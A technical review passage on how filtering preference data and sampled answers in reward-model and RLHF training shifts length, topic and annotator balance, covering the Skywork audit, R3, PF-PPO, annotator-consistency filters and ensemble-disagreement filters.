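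If a model gives longer answers after training on filtered data, that does not show that the filter kept more pairs in which the longer response won. Gao and colleagues compared easy, medium and difficult pairs by the length of the chosen response and by how much longer it was than the rejected one. The difficult pairs, which the filter drops, tended to have longer responses, but the distributions overlapped so much that length was a poor guide to difficulty. The filter may instead have made an existing preference for length easier to learn, without changing how often longer responses win.

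On Argilla-7k, the few printed examples suggest the opposite bias, since the rejected responses in the easiest pairs ramble. In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt is to punctuate a short travel title. The rejected response is just the punctuated title, while the chosen one adds a paragraph about fjords and glaciers. Dropping such pairs would remove examples in which the longer response was preferred.

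### The Skywork audit

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether their filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* amplified systematic bias and concluded that the filter reduced it. They had used two reward models to help cut 40 million preference pairs to 26 million. The gold model trained only on labels that people had verified using search engines and other tools. The other trained on labels from language models, which had been given similar human-verified pairs as examples.

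The filter keeps a pair if the gold model agrees with its label and either the other reward model or a group of language-model judges does too. Developers can reuse discarded pairs by flipping their labels. For the audit, people judged random samples of pairs that the reward models had kept or flipped.

| Selector | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
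| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on language models' labels | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and the model above it | 86% | 92% |

The auditors judged that only 8% of the flipped pairs had the right label originally, compared with 40% for the older models. This is good evidence that a filter can discard mostly wrong labels. The gold model alone accounted for most of the improvement.

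However, the audit measures the accuracy of the labels, not the make-up of the remaining data. The perfect filter in the length example would score 100% and still raise the longer side's share from 73% to 79%. If the 8% figure held for all 14 million discarded pairs, the actual filter would have removed about 1.1 million correct labels. Liu and colleagues do not break the results down by length or topic, so the audit does not show whether those correct labels were spread evenly or concentrated among wins for shorter responses.

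The auditors may also share the preference for length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that how much of it is bias can't be determined from preference labels alone. If one raises the reward for long responses and lowers every annotator's estimated bias toward them by the same amount, the predicted probability of every judgement doesn't change.

RM-Bench gives some evidence of how much the finished reward models rely on style, because it includes pairs in which the worse response has the more polished style. On these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 86.5%, while Skywork's previous model of that size scored 49.3%. But the smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, still relied on style, scoring 54.8% on these pairs and 78.0% when the two responses had similar styles.

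The pipeline also relabelled many pairs, so these gains can't be attributed to filtering alone. Human verification seems to matter. After eight rounds of the pipeline's first stage, reward models trained on the filtered data averaged 79.0 on the benchmarks, compared with 74.2 for a version of the pipeline that used no human labels.

### Which topics survive

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the make-up of its reward-model data before and after each of two filters. The data started as 20,000 examples, with quotas for each source to balance the types of task. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then predicted every label, and an agreement filter dropped the examples where its prediction differed from the recorded label, leaving 13,772. Next, a difficulty filter dropped the examples that a 4-billion-parameter model got right in all five attempts, leaving 3,949.

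The table shows approximate retention rates, calculated from the published shares and rounded to the nearest 5%. The rates for the difficulty filter are percentages of the data that the agreement filter kept.

| Source | Content | Agreement filter | Difficulty filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Step-DPO | Mathematics | 95% | 25% |
| AceCodePair | Code | 90% | 40% |
| Skywork | General preferences | 75% | 15% |
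| Tulu 3 | General preferences | 75% | 20% |
| Feedback Collection | Scores against a rubric | 50% | 40% |
| Preference Collection | Comparisons against a rubric | 50% | 10% |
| UltraFeedback | General chat | 40% | 55% |
| All examples | | 70% | 30% |

Mathematics and code made up 30% of the examples at the start, 41% after the agreement filter and 47% at the end. Part of the difference arises because many labels in UltraFeedback and Feedback Collection are scores from 1 to 5, which are harder to match exactly than a choice between two responses. But Preference Collection, which consists of comparisons, also lost about half of its examples.

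The filters also shifted the labels toward the first response, which had won about as often as the second in the original comparisons. The order of two responses has nothing to do with their quality, so the selector probably favoured whichever came first. Having the selector judge each pair in both orders would expose this bias.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found a similar difference between code and other topics when they scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In the four datasets that cover a range of topics, the chosen response scored higher in 70–80% of pairs, so dropping the mismatches would remove 20–30% of each dataset. The fifth dataset contains only code and had fewer mismatches, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features make the worse response easier to identify. Filtering a mixture of these datasets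 would therefore increase the share of code, even if the labels were equally accurate in all five.

Djuhera and colleagues also found that editing, role-playing, brainstorming and planning each make up only 2–6% of the general datasets, so a filter could drop many of these pairs with little effect on the overall retention rate.

The mix of topics can affect what a model learns. In an extreme case, Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the code dataset alone. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 57.9% to 70.7%, but its score on a set of science questions fell from 55.0% to 45.1%.

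A topic's retention rate also depends on the selecting model's abilities. In R3, the judgments of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoner, matched nearly all the mathematics labels. The smaller models used for Selective DPO ranked many mathematics pairs as difficult, so its filter dropped them.

### Setting a threshold for each group

Developers who want to set thresholds by group, as some image methods do by class, first have to define the groups. For length, the groups could be pairs where the preferred response is clearly longer, pairs where it is clearly shorter, and pairs where the two responses are similar in length. A short script can count words and detect Markdown, but sorting prompts by topic requires a classifier. Djuhera and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model to assign each prompt to one of twelve categories.

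Dropping the same share of every group keeps the groups in proportion, but it can remove correct labels and leave errors in place. In the length example with 10% random errors, suppose the selector ranks the pairs within each group perfectly and the filter drops the worst 10% of each. Among the wins for longer responses, it removes all 21 errors but also 52 correct labels. Among the wins for shorter responses, it removes 27 errors and leaves another 52 errors in the data. Longer responses still win 73% of the pairs, but more than half of the errors remain.

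The threshold should therefore depend on each group's error rate, which people can estimate by checking a random sample, as long as they don't favour length themselves. With 200 pairs from a group, they could estimate an error rate of 29% to within about 6 percentage points. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest, for BA-DPO, estimating the annotators' shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased.

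Correcting for one bias does not necessarily correct others. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to responses and simulated annotators who favoured names associated with women and with Black people. Correcting only for gender removed 28% of the gender bias that DPO had absorbed, but only 1% of the racial bias. On MultiPref, they also tested an older method that penalises length. At its published strength, it cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share using Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Developers who set thresholds by length should therefore also check how much data they retain in each format.

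Checking every combination of groups soon requires a lot of judgements. Three length groups, three Markdown groups and twelve topics make 108 combinations, and checking 200 pairs in each would take 21,600 judgements. Many combinations would also have too few pairs to sample.

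## How preference filters treat annotators who disagree with the majority

The rare group in a preference dataset can also be a group of people. Suppose ten annotators each judge the same 100 preference pairs. Eight of them like detailed answers and make identical choices. Ana reads just as carefully but likes brief answers, so she makes the opposite choice in the 50 pairs where the two tastes conflict. Ben clicks at random without reading the answers. Both agree with the majority on about 50 of the 100 pairs, so a filter that removes annotators with low agreement treats them alike.

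If two of ten annotators disagree with the rest, removing both leaves eight people in perfect agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, criticises standard agreement measures, arguing that developers can reach a high score by removing annotators who disagree and then mistake the agreement for better data.

An annotator who disagrees with the majority may also be right. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded language about a minority group, which annotators from that group may recognise and most others miss.

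### Data that separate inattention from dissent

Other information can distinguish Ana from Ben.

| Check | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 50% | About 50% |
| Same choice on 20 repeated pairs | Nearly always | About 10 times |
| Shorter answer chosen where tastes conflict | 50 of 50 | About 25 of 50 |
| Factual test questions | Nearly all right | About half right |
| Response time | Longer on close pairs | Short on all pairs |

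Repeated pairs should appear in the opposite order the second time, or someone who always clicks the first answer will look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Test questions should have answers that don't depend on taste. If developers choose questions that most annotators agree on, Ana may fail them.

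Repeating a comparison still can't separate carelessness from a weak preference. An annotator who chooses one response 70% of the time will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, not far above Ben's 50%.

Response times can help here. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The evidence reaches the threshold sooner when the preference is strong. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

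Suppose seven of ten people prefer response a by a margin of 1, and three prefer b by a margin of 4. If everyone votes once, a would get about 52% of the votes on average, but the average margin favours b by 0.5. Response times reflect this difference in strength, because the three would decide in about half the time the seven take, on average. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. Their estimates also worked on real choices between payments at different times, while estimates from choices alone remained biased.

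However, the method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Ben's is close to zero, so his quick clicks would look like strong preferences. Developers would therefore need to remove careless annotators before using the method. Standard preference datasets also don't yet record response times.

### Agreement filters tested on known spammers

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, meaning annotators who don't do the task properly. In one dataset, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers. The first filter used each annotator's average agreement with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE,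 assumes each item has one true answer and estimates how often each person gives it.

The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than labeling everyone genuine, which is right 81% of the time. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

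Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out were less random than genuine annotators, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. If the majority rates 70 of 100 conversations as safe, someone who always clicks "safe" agrees with it 70% of the time, so an agreement filter would remove a careful dissenter first. Always clicking the first answer works less well on preference pairs in random order, where it gives only about 50% agreement. The evidence comes from just two datasets, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been wrongly classed as spammers.

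### Why people disagree, and what reward models learn from it

Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences found that taste and ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement than errors do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly found in a case study that disagreement came mainly from stable differences between annotators, not from random noise.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. But these and other personal traits, including psychological ones, explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Still, knowing someone's background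 is not enough to tell whether an unusual rating is sincere.

Reward models tend to obscure these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for two responses differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 points when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 points when most of them called a tie. The model therefore scored contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

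Language model judges also favor one side of a disagreement. When annotators disagreed about whether an assistant should comply with a request or refuse it, one judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A filter based on this judge would mostly discard votes for refusal.

### What removing inconsistent annotators does

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest filtering by each annotator's consistency instead of agreement with others. In their data, one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

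Their filtering analysis uses a different measure, because no one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. But PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of very different severity. Someone who rates five prompts about privacy 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 may be judging each one carefully, yet will have a ratio near 1 if their other ratings are similarly spread, while someone who rates all five at 90 will look consistent. The ratio therefore measures how far the theme determines a person's ratings, not whether they would give the same rating again.

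The abstract states that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results don't support either figure as a description of filtering:

- The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.
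- In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 majority labels, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the published figure may be the share of prompts on which the two halves disagree.

Some flips would also occur by chance on closely divided prompts. A comparison with a random half of the annotators would show how many, but the simulation does not include one.

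Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Carelessness could still explain part of the gap, since ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 average 50, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. If the consistent half averaged 63, the other half would have to rate entirely at random to produce the whole gap. However, on three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other. If half of the annotators had rated at random, the expected share would be at most 64%, even if the other half had been perfectly consistent.

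The filter therefore probably removes people with more permissive views as well as noise. Checking the demographic mix would not reveal this, because traits such as politics and education did not predict inconsistency. A better check would compare the two halves on clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts. Careless people would rate the harmless prompts too high and the harmful ones too low, while permissive people would have no reason to rate harmless prompts higher. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

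### Inferring attentiveness from users' choices

Chatbot companies sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. They can't easily repeat questions or set tests, because users choose the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different strength. If a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

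1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

When μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model 80% of the time, a half-attentive user 65%, and a user who clicks at random 50%. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices, without using the prompts or answers.

Cai and Li tested filtering users by attentiveness on 400 simulated users with about 50 judgements each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four tests, its win rate against the untrained model was 1 to 6 points higher than when they trained on everyone's choices. An intermediate share of users was best, because keeping too many let in careless choices and keeping too few left too little data. Keeping about 80% worked best when average attentiveness was 0.75, but a stricter filter was better when it was 0.5. Filtering did not help when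 both answers came from the same model.

The main analysis assumes that all attentive users share one known average preference, μ, between the two models. If the stronger model writes longer answers, Ana might choose it only half the time, and the method would give her the same attentiveness score as Ben. Someone who chose the weaker model 40 times out of 50 would also get the lowest score, even though random clicking would produce that result only about once in 80,000 tries.

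The experiment can't measure this harm, because the same reward model supplied every simulated user's preferences and judged the results. None of the simulated users was both careful and in the minority. Cai and Li show in another simulation that the method can estimate a separate μ for each group of users, but it requires each user's group as input.

### Keeping only the labels that a general model contradicts

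Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, reverse the usual filter. They adapt a general reward model to one country's preferences. To find what is distinctive about those preferences, they keep the pairs in which the general model prefers the response the annotator rejected.

They then weight each pair by e^(margin/β), capped at 1, where the margin comes from the general model and β controls how quickly the weight falls. Mild disagreements therefore count more than strong ones. With β at 1, a margin of −0.5 gives a weight of 0.61, while a margin of −3 gives only 0.05.

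The table shows an OpenAssistant reward model's average accuracy across seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. The last column covers only the test pairs that the general model gets wrong.

| Country data used for training | All test pairs | Pairs the general model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% |
| All pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Contradicted pairs, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
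| Contradicted pairs, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Tuned version, weighted | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering without weights did worse than guessing. Every pair in the training data contradicted the general model, so the new model learned to reverse the general model's judgements, including many that people in the country shared. We can infer from the figures that it got only about 35% of those shared judgements right.

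Weighting reversed most of the damage. The weighted version learned more of the distinctive preferences than training on all pairs did, with similar overall accuracy. The tuned version had the highest overall accuracy, but on the distinctive pairs it was barely better than training on all pairs. It also used a looser threshold, which lets in pairs where the general model mildly agrees with the annotator. Filtering did not help with a larger reward model, Tülu 3, where accuracy was 62.9% with all pairs, 63.0% with weights alone and 61.8% with the tuned filter.

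The choice of pairs mattered for the OpenAssistant model. In a separate comparison, Oh and colleagues applied the same weights to pairs chosen by their filter and to the same number of random pairs. Accuracy was 63.7% with the filter and 60.3% with random selection.

This kind of filter also keeps labeling errors. Suppose a country's dataset has 1,000 pairs, and its people really differ from the general model on 150 of them. If annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs, the filter keeps 135 distinctive preferences and 85 mistakes on the other pairs. Wrong labels rise from 10% of the full dataset to 39% of the pairs kept. Giving large disagreements less weight reduces the influence of these mistakes, but it also suppresses the country's strongest distinctive preferences. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a large disagreement may be an error.

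### How careless labels harm minorities

Keeping every dissenting label would not protect minorities. Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to a minority group and five randomly chosen annotators label each item. About a third of the items then have no label from the group, and another 41% have exactly one. If that one person clicks carelessly, the item has no other label from the group to offset the mistake. The majority usually has several labels per item, so a single error matters less.

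In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated two groups of annotators who disagreed on some items, with 150 annotators and 500 items in total. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability by comparison with their own group, and infers a separate true label for each group. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods that assume a single true label got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, one of the older methods.

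NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels still fell by an average of 4.2% when the share of careless labels rose from zero to 25%. The method also requires a record of each annotator's group and assumes that careful members of a group always agree. It would fail to protect Ana if the recorded groups were based on age or nationality and her taste for brief answers was unrelated to either.

Asking annotators to review their own work doesn't require groups. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and later checked whether each explanation supported its label. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own labels, so part of the apparent disagreement was error. It reached 0.69 when other annotators checked the labels too. Review by others finds more mistakes, but it brings back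 the original problem that Ana's eight colleagues might reject her choices.

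## Filtering sampled answers by the reward model's score

During reinforcement learning, there are no human labels to show when a reward model's score is wrong. Developers can still filter the language model's answers if they know which scores to trust. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that very high and very low scores were more reliable than middling ones, so they filter answers by score.

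Researchers compared a reward model's scores with the correctness of answers on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with test cases that show whether an answer works. A language model wrote ten answers to each problem, and the reward model scored them. The researchers then grouped answers with similar scores and measured the share of each group that was correct. Over ten repetitions, this share varied less among the highest and lowest scores than among those in the middle. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of programming problems and two sets of school mathematics problems.

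Sampling error explains part of the pattern. In a group of 100 answers, the measured share of correct answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points if half are correct, but only about 2 points if 95% are. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would therefore look less consistent at middling scores. A middling score is still a poor guide to any single answer, which could easily be right or wrong.

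### How policy filtration works

The method, PF-PPO, adds a filter to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes N answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores and ranks them.
3. A fixed rule assigns each rank a probability, and the algorithm draws answers accordingly.
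4. PPO trains the language model on the answers drawn.

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules for choosing among sampled answers. Best-of-N always draws the top answer, as rejection sampling does. Best-random draws the top answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random, so with five answers, each of the other four has a 12.5% chance. Best-worst draws the top or bottom answer with equal probability.

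They choose a filtering rule before training by calculating R² between the rewards and the actual scores, again using groups of similarly scored answers. R² on the starting model's answers was 0.89 without a filter, 0.45 with best-of-N, 0.92 with best-random and 0.95 with best-worst.

However, R² also rises when the rewards are more spread out, even if each one is no more reliable. Suppose an answer's quality equals its reward plus a random error with a variance of 0.25, and equal numbers of answers have rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The rewards have a variance of 0.67, so R² is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.25), or 0.73. Dropping the answers with a reward of 0 raises R² to 0.80, and keeping only those with a reward of 1 lowers it to zero. The low figure for best-of-N therefore isn't evidence that top scores are unreliable.

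### Gains by task

The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a 6.7-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt. MBPP is a set of basic Python problems, and the LeetCode problems come from programming contests.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| Standard PPO | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO on all N answers | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
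| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The abstract gives gains of 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0%, which match relative improvements over rival systems. The comparison with PPO on all N answers shows the effect of filtering more clearly, with best-random gaining 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 points. Those gains amount to about four more problems on HumanEval and five on LeetCode. The researchers also took each method's best result from five epochs, so chance could account for much of any single gain, though both rules improved all three scores.

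Zhang and colleagues also tried score thresholds and weights that favour extreme scores. These did about as well, as long as they kept some low-scoring answers. R² predicted the results only roughly. In this comparison, the paper reports an R² of 0.84 for best-random instead of 0.92. The 0.84 is lower than the R² with no filter, yet best-random did best on HumanEval.

In mathematics, best-random raised accuracy over standard PPO from 84.1% to 86.2% on one benchmark and from 92.3% to 95.1% on another, though the gains may come partly from sampling several answers. Accuracy on the first benchmark also rose by 1.7 points when a check against the known answer replaced the reward model. That check makes few errors, so removing unreliable rewards can't explain the whole benefit.

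A wider test compared PF-PPO with standard PPO on eight kinds of task. PF-PPO's accuracy was 2.3 points higher in logic, 1.9 in knowledge, 1.7 in instruction following and 1.1 in mathematics, but 0.2 points lower in code, the domain of the main experiments.

### Close cases drop out again

Like small-loss selection, PF-PPO favours examples on which the model's confidence is high. Suppose five answers score 2.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and −1.5. The best-worst strategy keeps the first and last. As a preference pair, they would have a loss of 0.03, the smallest of any pair. It discards the middle three answers, even if one is correct and the others contain subtle mistakes.

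PF-PPO uses the reward model's score as both the label and the measure of confidence, so a confident mistake passes the filter. In small-loss selection, such a mistake can produce a large loss because the method compares the model's prediction with a separate label.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of programs that convert fractions to decimals and put repeating digits in brackets. The reward model gave a high score to a program that would write one third as 0(.3) instead of 0.(3). It gave a low score to a correct program, apparently because that program packed several operations into one line. Training on both would push the language model towards the wrong program and away from the correct one.

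The researchers also suggest that novel solutions are harder for reward models to score accurately. If those solutions get middling scores, the filter will remove many of them. They report that PF-PPO's model tended to use standard approaches, and they consider this an advantage because the programs are easier to read. However, they illustrate this with only one problem.

### Why the top score overstates quality

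An answer can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute. Suppose the answers to a prompt vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error of the same size. Half of the variance in the scores is then true quality, a share that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls reliability. If both quality and error follow bell curves centred on zero, the top answer looks like this on average:

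| Answers sampled | Top answer's score | Its true quality | Its error | Quality of the best answer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Choosing the top-scoring answer still improves quality, but half of its apparent lead is error. With a more reliable reward model (reliability 0.8), the top of 16 answers would score 1.97, and only 0.39 of that would be error.

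A fixed threshold causes the same problem. If an answer's true quality is 1 point below the threshold and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the answer passes 16% of the time. When it passes, the error averages about 1.5 points, according to a calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026).

Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but a reward model's bias towards length favours long answers on every prompt.

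An overrated answer can also affect how training treats the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that GRPO treats every score in a group as equally reliable. Suppose four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 13, and the 13 is a mistake. The answer that scored 6 is below the average of 7, so GRPO lowers its probability, although it may be the best of the four.

### When low-scoring answers help

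The lowest-scoring answer is also ranked there partly because of error, but comparing it with the top answer is still informative. In the example with five answers and a reliability of 0.5, the top answer is truly better than the bottom one just over 90% of the time, whereas the higher-scoring of two randomly picked answers is better only 75% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are equally large at every score, so keeping both extremes can help even if extreme scores are no more reliable than middle ones.

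Reinforcement learning also needs contrast between good and bad answers. Zhang and colleagues say best-of-N did so poorly in PF-PPO because it lacked this contrast. Methods that only imitate good answers don't need bad ones. One such method, BOND, reached 80.8% on HumanEval by learning from top-scoring answers. To give training the strongest contrast, *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) selects the set of answers whose rewards vary most, and proves that some combination of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers always achieves this maximum.

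Choosing answers with more extreme scores does not always improve DPO training. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained models on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Results stopped improving or got worse as they increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200. With 200 answers, the best choice for the rejected response was usually one about two standard deviations below the average score, rather than the lowest-scoring one. For an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, pairing that response with one two standard deviations above the average gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual method.

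The highest-scoring answer still worked well as the chosen response, so overestimated scores don't seem to have caused the decline. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers had the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be too easy to tell apart from a good one.

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) independently tested PF-PPO's rules using GRPO and two Qwen3 models. With a learned reward model on HH-RLHF, best-random raised the average score from a language-model judge by 0.02 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while best-worst made almost no difference. On mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, which has no intermediate scores to remove, both rules lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. GRPO also trains on several answers per prompt, which may be why *GEOALIGN* did not find the gains that Zhang and colleagues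 got with an answer check.

Keeping only the answers with extreme scores should be riskier when the wrong scores are also extreme. Zhou and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by changing the scores of 10% of the answers, replacing below-average scores with the group's highest and above-average scores with its lowest. Plain GRPO lost about 10% of its improvement in reward over the original model, best-random 11% and best-worst 13%. The differences are small but in the expected direction.

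### Filtering by disagreement among reward models

If several reward models score the same answer, developers can drop the answers on which the scores differ most. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what this filter misses. They divide each model's error into a part c that all J models share and a part u that is specific to the model. If these parts are independent, then

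variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second formula. Suppose four reward models score two kinds of answer. On the first kind, Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.2, so the average score's error variance is 1.05 and the disagreement is 0.15. On the second, Var(c) is 0.1 and Var(u) is 2, so the error variance is 0.6 and the disagreement is 1.5. A disagreement filter would drop mostly the second kind, although its average scores are more accurate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, so detecting it requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

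In their tests, averaging four reward models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. The 1.5 figure may be too low, because they measured quality with another model, and that model's mistakes look like errors the four share.

Another test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small language model, and only 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Penalising answers on which the reward models disagreed raised this to 10.8%, or one more problem.

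In Liu and colleagues' Skywork audit of preference labels, requiring two older reward models to agree added little. People agreed with 71% of the labels the pair kept, compared with 69% and 72% when each model filtered alone. The models in low-compute ensembles may share even more errors. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) share one network, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in their separate final layers.

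Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, filtered answers much more strictly. Three copies of a language model scored each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. If the three scores didn't vary too much, the filter, DMAPO, kept the answer as a good example when all were at least 7 or as a bad example when all were at most 4. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 points from each score. DMAPO kept 1,871 of 54,236 answers (3.45%).

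Training Mistral-7B on these answers raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-part questions, from 7.41 to 7.50. Training on the same number of random answers lowered it to 7.10. Without the fourth copy's small deductions, the filter kept 2,043 answers, and training on them lowered the score to 7.24. Agreement among the three evaluators therefore wasn't enough to produce the improvement, and such a small correction had a surprisingly large effect. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method lowered the score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

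The filter hardly narrowed the range of topics. The selected answers covered 184 of 200 clusters of similar content, compared with 187 for a random sample of the same size. Mistral's mathematics score still fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have rejected long derivations. Ordinary DPO lowered the score further, to 4.70, so the filter may not be the only cause.

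Disagreement can also reflect a conflict between goals. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains with separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness, and drops an answer if it is above its group's average on one and below on the other. A softer version divides the absolute value of the combined advantage by the sum of the absolute values of the individual advantages, and compares the result with a threshold. With equal weights, advantages of 1.2 for usefulness and −0.3 for harmlessness give 0.9/1.5, or 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.8.

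The strict version raised the combined score from 5.60 to 5.70 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the same reward models supplied both the training signal and the final scores. On tool use, where the rewards were for correctness and length, accuracy was 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than with the best alternative for each of three models, but these differences were within the variation between runs. The filter removes answers that are more useful but less harmless, or the reverse, and these may be the answers that could help a model learn to balance the two.

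## Filtering problems by pass rate when the verifier makes mistakes

In mathematics and programming, a verifier can replace the learned reward model. It compares a final answer with a reference answer or runs a program against tests. Developers then filter problems by pass rate, usually dropping those where all sampled answers pass or all fail.

GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so it learns nothing when all the rewards are equal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), tested this on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the updates came mostly from the penalty for straying from the reference model.

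*Where Groups Split* (2026) gives p^G + (1 − p)^G as the chance that all G answers in a group get the same reward, where p is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 0.2, this chance is 41% for four answers, 17% for eight and 3% for 16.

*DAPO* drops these groups mainly because of problems that the model always solves. These problems become more common as the model improves, so fewer problems in each batch contribute to the update, and the update becomes noisier. The system reached the same performance sooner when mixed groups replaced the dropped ones. This is an argument about efficiency, and *DAPO* assumes that the rewards are correct.

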